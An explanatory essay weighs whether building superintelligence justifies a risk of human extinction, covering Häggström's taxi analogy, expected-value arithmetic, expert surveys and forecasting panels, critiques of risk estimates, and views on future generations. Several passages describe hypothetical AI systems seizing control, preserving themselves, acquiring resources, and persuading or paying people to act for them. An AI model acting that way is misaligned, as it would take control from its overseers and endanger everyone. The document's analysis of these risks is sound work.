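# Whether building superintelligence is worth a risk of human extinction, and how far the choice rests with a few leaders

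## The argument and the people it is addressed to

Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. Many AI researchers, and some of those companies' leaders, think it might kill everyone. Some people argue that building it is morally indefensible even if the chance of extinction is small, because a small chance multiplied by eight billion lives is still an enormous expected loss. They add that a few company heads and political leaders could lower the chance by choosing differently. Opponents dispute nearly every step of this argument, including the size of the risk and the idea that any one leader can change it.

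The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger declines, as nearly anyone would. Someone with forty years to live has about 21 million minutes left, so a 1% risk of death means losing 210,000 minutes on average to save five.

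Häggström was writing in August 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. In his view, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, faced the same kind of choice. Häggström thought the release would give many millions of customers a useful product, but with some chance that the AI would be both able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill them all.

Häggström also names three differences between the two cases. First, the passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Second, GPT-5 might do vastly more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people rather than four, along with the rest of the biosphere. Third, the driver asks for permission first, whereas Altman had asked very few people, or perhaps none. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman a stronger duty of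 restraint than the driver has.

The missing permission does seem to count against Altman, but the other points are less clear. An unknown probability may turn out to be lower than 1% as well as higher, so not knowing it does not by itself increase the expected loss. The uncertainty matters more for deciding who has the burden of proof, and Häggström would require developers to prove before release that the risk is small. Judging the stakes means comparing the possible gain with the possible loss, and a ride that could gain only five minutes is a poor guide to that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, a comparison that Häggström quotes with dismay in *Full speed ahead!*

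OpenAI did release GPT-5 and humanity survived, but that does little to show that the company knew beforehand that the release would be safe. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found ignition very unlikely, yet closed their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people in charge of the test did not know that. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, wrote that the risks needed further research, and released it.

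### The terms

The argument is about where the development of AI models leads. GPT-5 was not superintelligent, and neither is any model on public sale in December 2026. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) has in mind systems that can outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world, though still within the laws of physics and the limits of computation.

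Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or humanity want it to pursue. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and people often confuse it with the chance of extinction alone. When AI researchers give their odds of "doom", some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If AI systems ruled forever over a surviving human population, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it should not be counted as eight billion deaths. The extinction probability, p, therefore covers only the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone.

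The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If parking costs $4 and one unpaid car in ten gets a $60 fine, a driver who skips paying loses an average of 0.1 × $60, or $6. Paying is therefore better on average, even though the driver who skips comes out ahead nine times out of ten. A gamble that will probably go well can still be a bad one, which is why proponents of the argument object to superintelligence even though they grant that it will probably not kill anyone.

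### Why such an AI might kill everyone

Häggström's case for taking the danger seriously has three parts. First, it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, because evolution is an imperfect designer that left human intelligence far below the maximum, and because thinking is a kind of information processing that does not require living tissue. Second, such a machine may come soon. Häggström concedes that this is more debatable, but many experts' forecasts have shrunk from decades to single-digit years, and AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement. Third, the machine's goals may differ from ours. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence and gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Developers already see misaligned behavior in their systems despite trying to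 remove it. The lack of a robot body would offer little protection, since an AI with internet access can use online tools and persuade or pay people to act for it.

Häggström is fairly tentative about whether alien goals would lead to universal death, writing of conflict and "possibly even the end of humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more definite. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, they write that if people rush to build a smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely use up the Earth for resources to pursue some goal of its own, killing humanity as a side effect.

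The claim about timing has gained support since Häggström wrote. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, were improving at about twice the previous rate. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that* (2026), the researchers attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI tools and found no clear bottleneck ahead. The claim about goals remains the hardest to test, because nobody has a superintelligent system to examine.

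Superintelligence could also lead to extinction without turning against people. Nielsen argues that the deeper danger is the power it would give whoever uses it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but other developers can copy the underlying ideas and leave out the safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Someone who finds robot takeovers implausible may therefore still have reason to put p above zero. These considerations make extinction a possibility to take seriously, but they don't yield a figure for p, and published guesses range from close to zero to 99.99%.

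### The sum

With a world population of eight billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance means 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War, and a 10% chance means 800 million.

Häggström works out only the smallest of these figures, for a single model, and calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The figure is an expected value, representing a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, with no deaths otherwise. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses, and Häggström declines to conclude from the multiplication alone that a one-in-a-million risk is forbidden. Worries about the multiplication are much weaker at 1% or 10%, probabilities that doctors and insurers handle every day.

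The probability p has to cover the whole course of building superintelligence, however many products are released along the way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction probability a person would accept from continued AI development, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If 2% is tolerable for GPT-5, a company could say the same of GPT-6 and GPT-7, and its competitors could say it of their own models. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the thirty-fifth.

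### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Building superintelligence soon has some extinction probability p.
2. The loss would be at least the lives of everyone now alive.
3. The gains from building it soon do not make up for that risk.
4. The right way to judge such a gamble is by its expected value, or by some stricter standard.
5. Particular leaders can change p by what they decide.

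If expected value is the standard, the argument depends mostly on premise 3. Even a large p could be acceptable if the gains were large enough, so the dispute becomes one about quantities. The word "soon" also matters, because people who built superintelligence twenty years later and more safely might still get most of its benefits. The risk therefore has to be outweighed by only the gains that humanity would lose by waiting. Under a stricter standard, the gains count for less. For instance, someone who believes that no one may gamble with other people's lives without their consent can reject the project without first estimating its benefits.

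If the first four premises are true, building superintelligence soon is a bad gamble for humanity. If humanity could decide as one body, it should decline. But it does not decide that way, and those premises do not settle what any actual person should do. Similarly, someone can be convinced that the world would be better off without nuclear weapons and still not know what a particular president should do about them.

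That is why the argument needs premise 5. Suppose Altman shut down OpenAI's work on superintelligence and a rival built the same system a month later, with the same care. The extinction probability would not change, and the shutdown would have spared no one. It might even do harm, if the remaining firms were more careless. But if one of Altman's decisions lowered p by one hundredth of a percentage point, there would be 800,000 fewer expected deaths, even though the change would be far too small for anyone to detect. So a leader's choice can matter enormously even if it lowers p only slightly, as long as it really does lower it.

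People in the AI industry disagree about how far anyone's choices shape the outcome. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which leaves little room for choice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposite view when the company's shares began trading in November 2026. NPR reported him saying there was "a gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and how it would go with an obsession with it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, objects to the phrase "probability of doom" because he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if forecasting the weather, when their own choices help determine the outcome.

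These leaders cannot plausibly plead ignorance, since Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023. Häggström suspects that they carry on for a mixture of reasons: they think someone else will build superintelligence if they do not, they believe humanity is better off if their own company gets there first, they are confident that they can solve alignment in time, and they face ordinary commercial pressure. He insists that explaining the behavior does not excuse it. However, the first of these reasons contradicts premise 5, and if it is correct, it would excuse quite a lot.

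### Who decides

As of December 2026, a handful of company heads make the most direct decisions: Altman at OpenAI, Amodei at Anthropic, Sundar Pichai at Google's parent Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Demis Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement as head of Google DeepMind, no longer runs it. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations in August 2026 and reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

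These people are not equally free. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a trust with a public-benefit mission appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the founders and voting shareholders together could dissolve the trust, and the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. Power at SpaceX remained concentrated in Musk's hands after its stock listing. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial arm, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Investors have no direct say over safety tests, but a falling share price also puts pressure on leaders.

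Governments have authority over the companies. The US government showed that it can hold back a model when it had OpenAI restrict access to GPT-5.6 in June, as Techzine's *OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 and IPO* reported. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks governments bear the main responsibility. He told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that company heads understand the danger but that world leaders can act collectively, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Häggström wants the companies to stop but doubts that asking them will be enough, so he looks to regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements. Those agreements would have to include China, where the government can overrule the heads of Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, who make their companies' decisions. Häggström thinks Chinese leaders are probably no more eager than American ones to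 destroy the world.

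## How likely extinction is, and whether the number can be trusted

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This figure is closer to a probability of extinction than most from company insiders, because Hubinger named both an outcome (everyone dies) and a period.

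Most of the famous estimates are vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another of his estimates, a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". A permanent dictatorship would fit either description. Yet in June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put Amodei's range next to Elon Musk's estimate of an up to 20% risk that AI destroys the world, and told readers that AI's makers saw perhaps a 1 in 5 chance that it "wipes away our species". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, does mean extinction. Axios gives his estimate as 10–20% but doesn't say over what period.

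Some insiders avoid figures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in May 2026 of a "non-zero chance" that AI kills everyone, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Häggström had warned against "nonzero" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), because people tend to hear it as "very small". At the time, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%.

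The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome it describes. A 10% risk within a decade is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk spread evenly over the years to 2100 is about 0.14% a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability is informative only if its period, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected the companies' warnings were advertising, as outsiders sometimes do. A commercial motive could explain some of what executives say, but people outside these companies also put the risk of extinction well above zero.

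### Surveys and forecasting panels

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its results, from 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 results for its human comparison in November 2026.

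Two forecasting projects asked narrower questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a months-long tournament on existential risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 of them completed both the first and eighth rounds. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth round, held in May and June 2026, which covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

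| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Period and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No period | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
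| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

Only the tournament figures are about extinction alone, and the forecasters gave them before the release of ChatGPT. The 2026 panel is much more recent, but its figures are for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave more than seven billion survivors.

The researchers' median estimate was 5%, but their answers varied widely. The middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of this risk is literal extinction, and suspects that the share is low. Grace has a better answer to the charge that worried people were more likely to take part. Only 15% of those contacted did, but the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%.

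The wording of the question produced inconsistent answers. Grace's team asked some respondents, chosen at random, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and their median estimate was 10%. That is twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways those advances could end in disaster. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%.

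Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI language models, and their answers agreed far more closely than the researchers' did. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models had learned from human writing, probably including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

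### The risk if someone builds it

Anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence needs to know the chance of extinction if it is built. Most published figures give the overall chance of extinction, which also depends on whether anyone builds it in the period covered. If Hubinger thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, an overall risk of 10% would imply a risk of about 20% once it arrived, leaving aside disasters from weaker AI.

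The panel's answers can also be roughly converted in the other direction, into an overall risk. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier round gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves about half for something in between. Weighting the table's 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow by these chances gives an overall risk of between 4% and 8%, depending on whether the risk from intermediate progress is closer to the slow or the rapid figure. This calculation mixes averages with medians, and slow progress until 2030 could still lead to superintelligence later. Even so, an expert could consistently give 5% for AI in general and 10% for the kind of AI the companies are trying to build.

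Overall estimates also include a guess about how people will respond to the danger. Sundar Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic because humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk grew. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules. They may well be right, but if a forecast is low because it assumes people will change course, it doesn't justify continuing on the present one.

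Other estimates assume that nobody intervenes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that building superintelligence "without more robust alignment" would make humanity lose control of it permanently. He says that "most people could die" as a result, which is short of extinction.

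### One release and the whole program

The risk from a single release can be far smaller than the risk from the program it belongs to. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems that improve themselves. A company could therefore truthfully call every release so far low-risk while taking part in a project that its own safety staff consider extremely dangerous.

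Small risks can also accumulate. In the earlier example of an independent 2% risk per release, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases and 49% after 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk of each one to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose every release relies on the same alignment method, there is a 2% chance that this method doesn't work on systems smarter than humans, and the first such system would kill everyone if the method failed. The other 34 releases would then add no risk, and the total would stay at 2%. The releases are probably partly independent, since developers reuse their methods but apply them to models with new abilities. Each safe release is some evidence that the methods work, though perhaps not much. As Häggström points out, no model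 has yet been capable enough to fully challenge the companies' safety testing.

### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these estimates should guide governments. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases in the past, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to derive the figure from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts help them work out how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork in numerical form.

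These guesses differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a factor of at least 100. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a skeptical group's estimate was 0.1% and a concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference.

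Experts' estimates differ partly because they disagree about what AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Timing may also explain some of the difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, skeptical and concerned forecasters who debated each other were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe this century, but their medians for severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%.

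Track records are not enough to tell whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025. Even if one group had done better, that would not settle whose extinction estimates to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfectly accurate except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this flaw.

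The format of a question can greatly change the answer. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked the ordinary question. Grace replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%.

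Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, complain that the mathematical language of such estimates masks ignorance about the future while appealing to powerful decision-makers. They want attention to go to harms that are already happening.

Häggström accepts some of this, even though he puts the current risk well into double digits. When a reader of his blog asked where that figure came from, he replied that he could easily improvise a calculation but would not. He thought the uncertainties were too large for a model to provide real insight, so a calculation would lend the argument only "quasi-precision, superficial credence and unwarranted prestige". The reader answered that without a calculation nobody could check the claim or update it. That complaint seems fair, because "double-digit" is still a number, and Häggström's reasons for it, such as the lack of any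 convincing plan for alignment, are better evidence that AI is dangerous than that the risk is above 10%.

Attempts to calculate the risk partly support him. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the problem into a chain of steps, and by May 2022 he put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. Carlsmith concedes that adding steps tends to lower the result, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, arrived at 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI and argued that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But anyone who decides by expected value has to average over the possible levels of risk, and the high ones contribute most to the average. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the average is about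 15%.

### What remains without a reliable number

Lohn proposes stating the ignorance openly. If a die has one face showing a star, two blank faces and three that nobody has seen, the evidence shows only that between one and four of its six faces have stars. An expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% may have solid evidence on both sides. Or the expert may have evidence worth 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against it, and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. In the second case, the expert should neither announce an expected death toll nor call the project safe.

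Defenders of the argument can reply that they need only a reason to think p is above some threshold, not an exact figure. A risk modeler, in a comment on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends setting that threshold first, because the number matters only for a particular decision. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species.

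This helps the argument a good deal, but a lower bound needs evidence too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and nothing in the surveys could compel him to accept 1%. The dispute hardly matters if we use Price's threshold, since 0.01% is a thousand times higher than that threshold. But Price's comparison leaves out the benefits. People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases will accept a higher threshold than people who expect better chatbots.

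The objection also applies less to company heads than to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, where the state must justify restrictions to people who reasonably reject the premise. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. An executive who believes there is a 25% chance of disaster should still take that belief into account, even if it would not persuade a parliament.

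Häggström warned against assuming that the probability of extinction is low until someone proves otherwise, and not knowing the probability doesn't justify that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI forecasts to an unsupported claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. Sensible people would ignore that claim because they know of no aliens on the way, but large companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build superintelligence, and some of their own safety staff say they do not know how to control it.

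The record of existing AI cannot justify a low estimate either. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but only for current technology. NASA also lacked a large statistical record of shuttle launches before the *Challenger* disaster. Price recounts that its managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle eventually lost two of its 135 flights, so the engineers' subjective judgment was much closer than the official target. This does not show that the most worried people are always right, and ignorance is no reason to settle on 50%.

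### How low the risk would have to be

How low the extinction risk, p, must be depends on how much we would gain by building superintelligence soon. If only people now alive count, and count equally, building soon breaks even when p equals the number of lives it would save compared with waiting, divided by eight billion. If it would save 8 million lives, the argument against it fails once p is below 0.1%; for 80 million lives, the threshold is 1%.

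At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the expected loss is about 30 million lives, so the argument against building superintelligence holds unless the gains are very large. At LeCun's 0.01%, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, fewer than die on the world's roads each year, and the argument would be hard to defend. At 1 in 10 million it would be 800, and few people would give up a technology that cured even one common disease just to avoid that loss. At far lower probabilities, it is doubtful whether multiplying the probability by the number of lives is a good way to judge the risk. Häggström would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing the street.

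## What would be lost: everyone alive, or all future generations too

Premise 2 puts the loss at eight billion lives or more. It could be far more, because extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether those future lives count. On the person-affecting view, we should count only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, we should also count the lives of people who may never be born.

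In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or the last two. At today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill another 80 million. If only deaths count, the first difference is about a hundred times greater. Parfit thought the second was much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild civilization and have descendants for a very long time.

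Most people disagree with Parfit at first. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) put his comparison to British participants, with 80% killed instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step to extinction was the bigger one. The share rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a long and much happier future for the survivors' descendants. An American sample gave lower figures but the same pattern. Many people apparently leave future generations out of the comparison because they aren't thinking about them, though the 77% depended on assuming a utopia that nobody can promise.

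### The sum with future people in it

In 2013 Nick Bostrom estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion, if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years and each lives for a century. He considered this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers. When Häggström includes these future lives, the expected death toll from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction rises from 8,000 to 10 billion. Nearly all of those 10 billion people would never be born, rather than die, which is why the two views treat them differently.

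The break-even risk changes just as much. For a gain of 80 million lives, it falls from 1% when only people alive today are counted to about 1 in 125 million when future generations are included, as long as those generations could still get the technology later.

People who hold the impersonal view need not oppose superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that an aligned system could help humanity avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. If never building superintelligence left humanity more likely to die out from other causes, the impersonal view would favor building it at some point. But there would be little reason to hurry. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower existential risk.

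### What is bad about extinction

The case for the person-affecting view starts from the idea that someone who never exists cannot miss anything. A couple who decide not to have children do not wrong the children they might have had. Public opinion gives the impersonal view only weak support. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether one more happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint.

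Parfit also raised a problem for the person-affecting view. A decision as large as whether to build superintelligence would affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other choice. If an AI system were going to kill everyone in 200 years, a strict version of the view would therefore give those deaths almost no weight today. Few people find that acceptable, although many also doubt that extinction would wrong the 10¹⁶ people who would never live.

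The philosopher Émile Torres classifies the positions by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, a world without people is also bad, because future happy lives are never lived, or because science, art and other long projects are left unfinished. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better, usually because human suffering or damage to nature would stop.

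Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that it would be terrible if an AI killed all eight billion people, for example with engineered viruses. On an equivalence view, this would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims. Torres mostly holds this view and still wants strong measures against such catastrophes. A further-loss theorist would also count the lost future, which would far outweigh the killing for someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers. Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing too, since they want humanity to die out voluntarily.

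The two views differ on cases where humanity ends without anyone dying early. Suppose an AI persuaded everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. This would be unobjectionable on an equivalence view but a tragedy on a further-loss view.

The two ways of counting the loss also differ on how much it matters what replaces us. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI. Someone who cares mainly about how much happiness or knowledge the future contains might therefore regard extinction as a smaller loss if conscious, flourishing machines took over, though this would not help the people those machines killed. Counting the far future can thus weaken the objection to superintelligence as well as strengthen it.

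Extinction could involve losses beyond the deaths themselves that don't depend on the number of future people. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of their American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, while roughly a quarter thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Someone can accept all three reasons and think extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths without thinking it is a million times worse.

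### If the future is likely to be short

Even someone who gives future people full weight may overestimate the value of preventing extinction. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think extinction is likely should expect a short future, and so should expect less benefit from preventing extinction.

Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one as well, a 51% chance of surviving three, and so on. The expected future is the sum of these chances, which is four centuries. Now suppose this century's risk is removed entirely but the risk in later centuries stays the same. The chances become 100%, 80%, 64% and so on, which add up to five centuries, one more than before.

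If the risk of extinction is the same every century, removing this century's risk adds exactly one century to the expected future, however high or low the risk is. With a risk of r per century, the expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries, and removing this century's risk raises it to 1/r. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the expected future is 999 centuries, but there is so little risk to remove that removing it for this century only raises the total to 1,000.

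If the population in the same model stays at eight billion and people live for a hundred years, each century contains eight billion lives. With a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, humanity would last five more centuries on average, so extinction now would lose an expected 40 billion lives. An added one-in-a-million risk from superintelligence would then mean an expected loss of 40,000 lives. That is five times the figure for living people alone, but far less than 10 billion.

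Thorstad challenges Bostrom's count in another paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He points out that lasting a billion years means surviving ten million centuries in a row. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of that, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the people who cite Bostrom's figure put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

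In the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a risk of human extinction always makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume before the disaster. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't help if the whole species dies out. A leader who expects humanity to die out soon anyway has less reason to protect its long-term future.

Defenders of the large numbers can escape this result if the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should try hard to survive, while the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%.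 If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Appeals to humanity's growing wisdom are vague, and although richer societies may spend more on safety, they may also invent more dangerous technology. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, saying in a footnote that it is too complicated for the paper. One reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper complained that this possibility was the main reason most people expected the danger to pass.

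That omission matters a great deal for superintelligence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, treats superintelligence as a transition that humanity either survives or does not, whereas the risk of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist. A benign superintelligence might also remove the other dangers permanently. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% to 10%, and acknowledges that this is only a subjective judgment. But even a 5% chance of Bostrom's future is worth 500 trillion lives in expectation, so the estimated loss from extinction is again very large.

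| Who counts, and how long humanity lasts | Lives at stake | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk every century | 40 billion | 40,000 |
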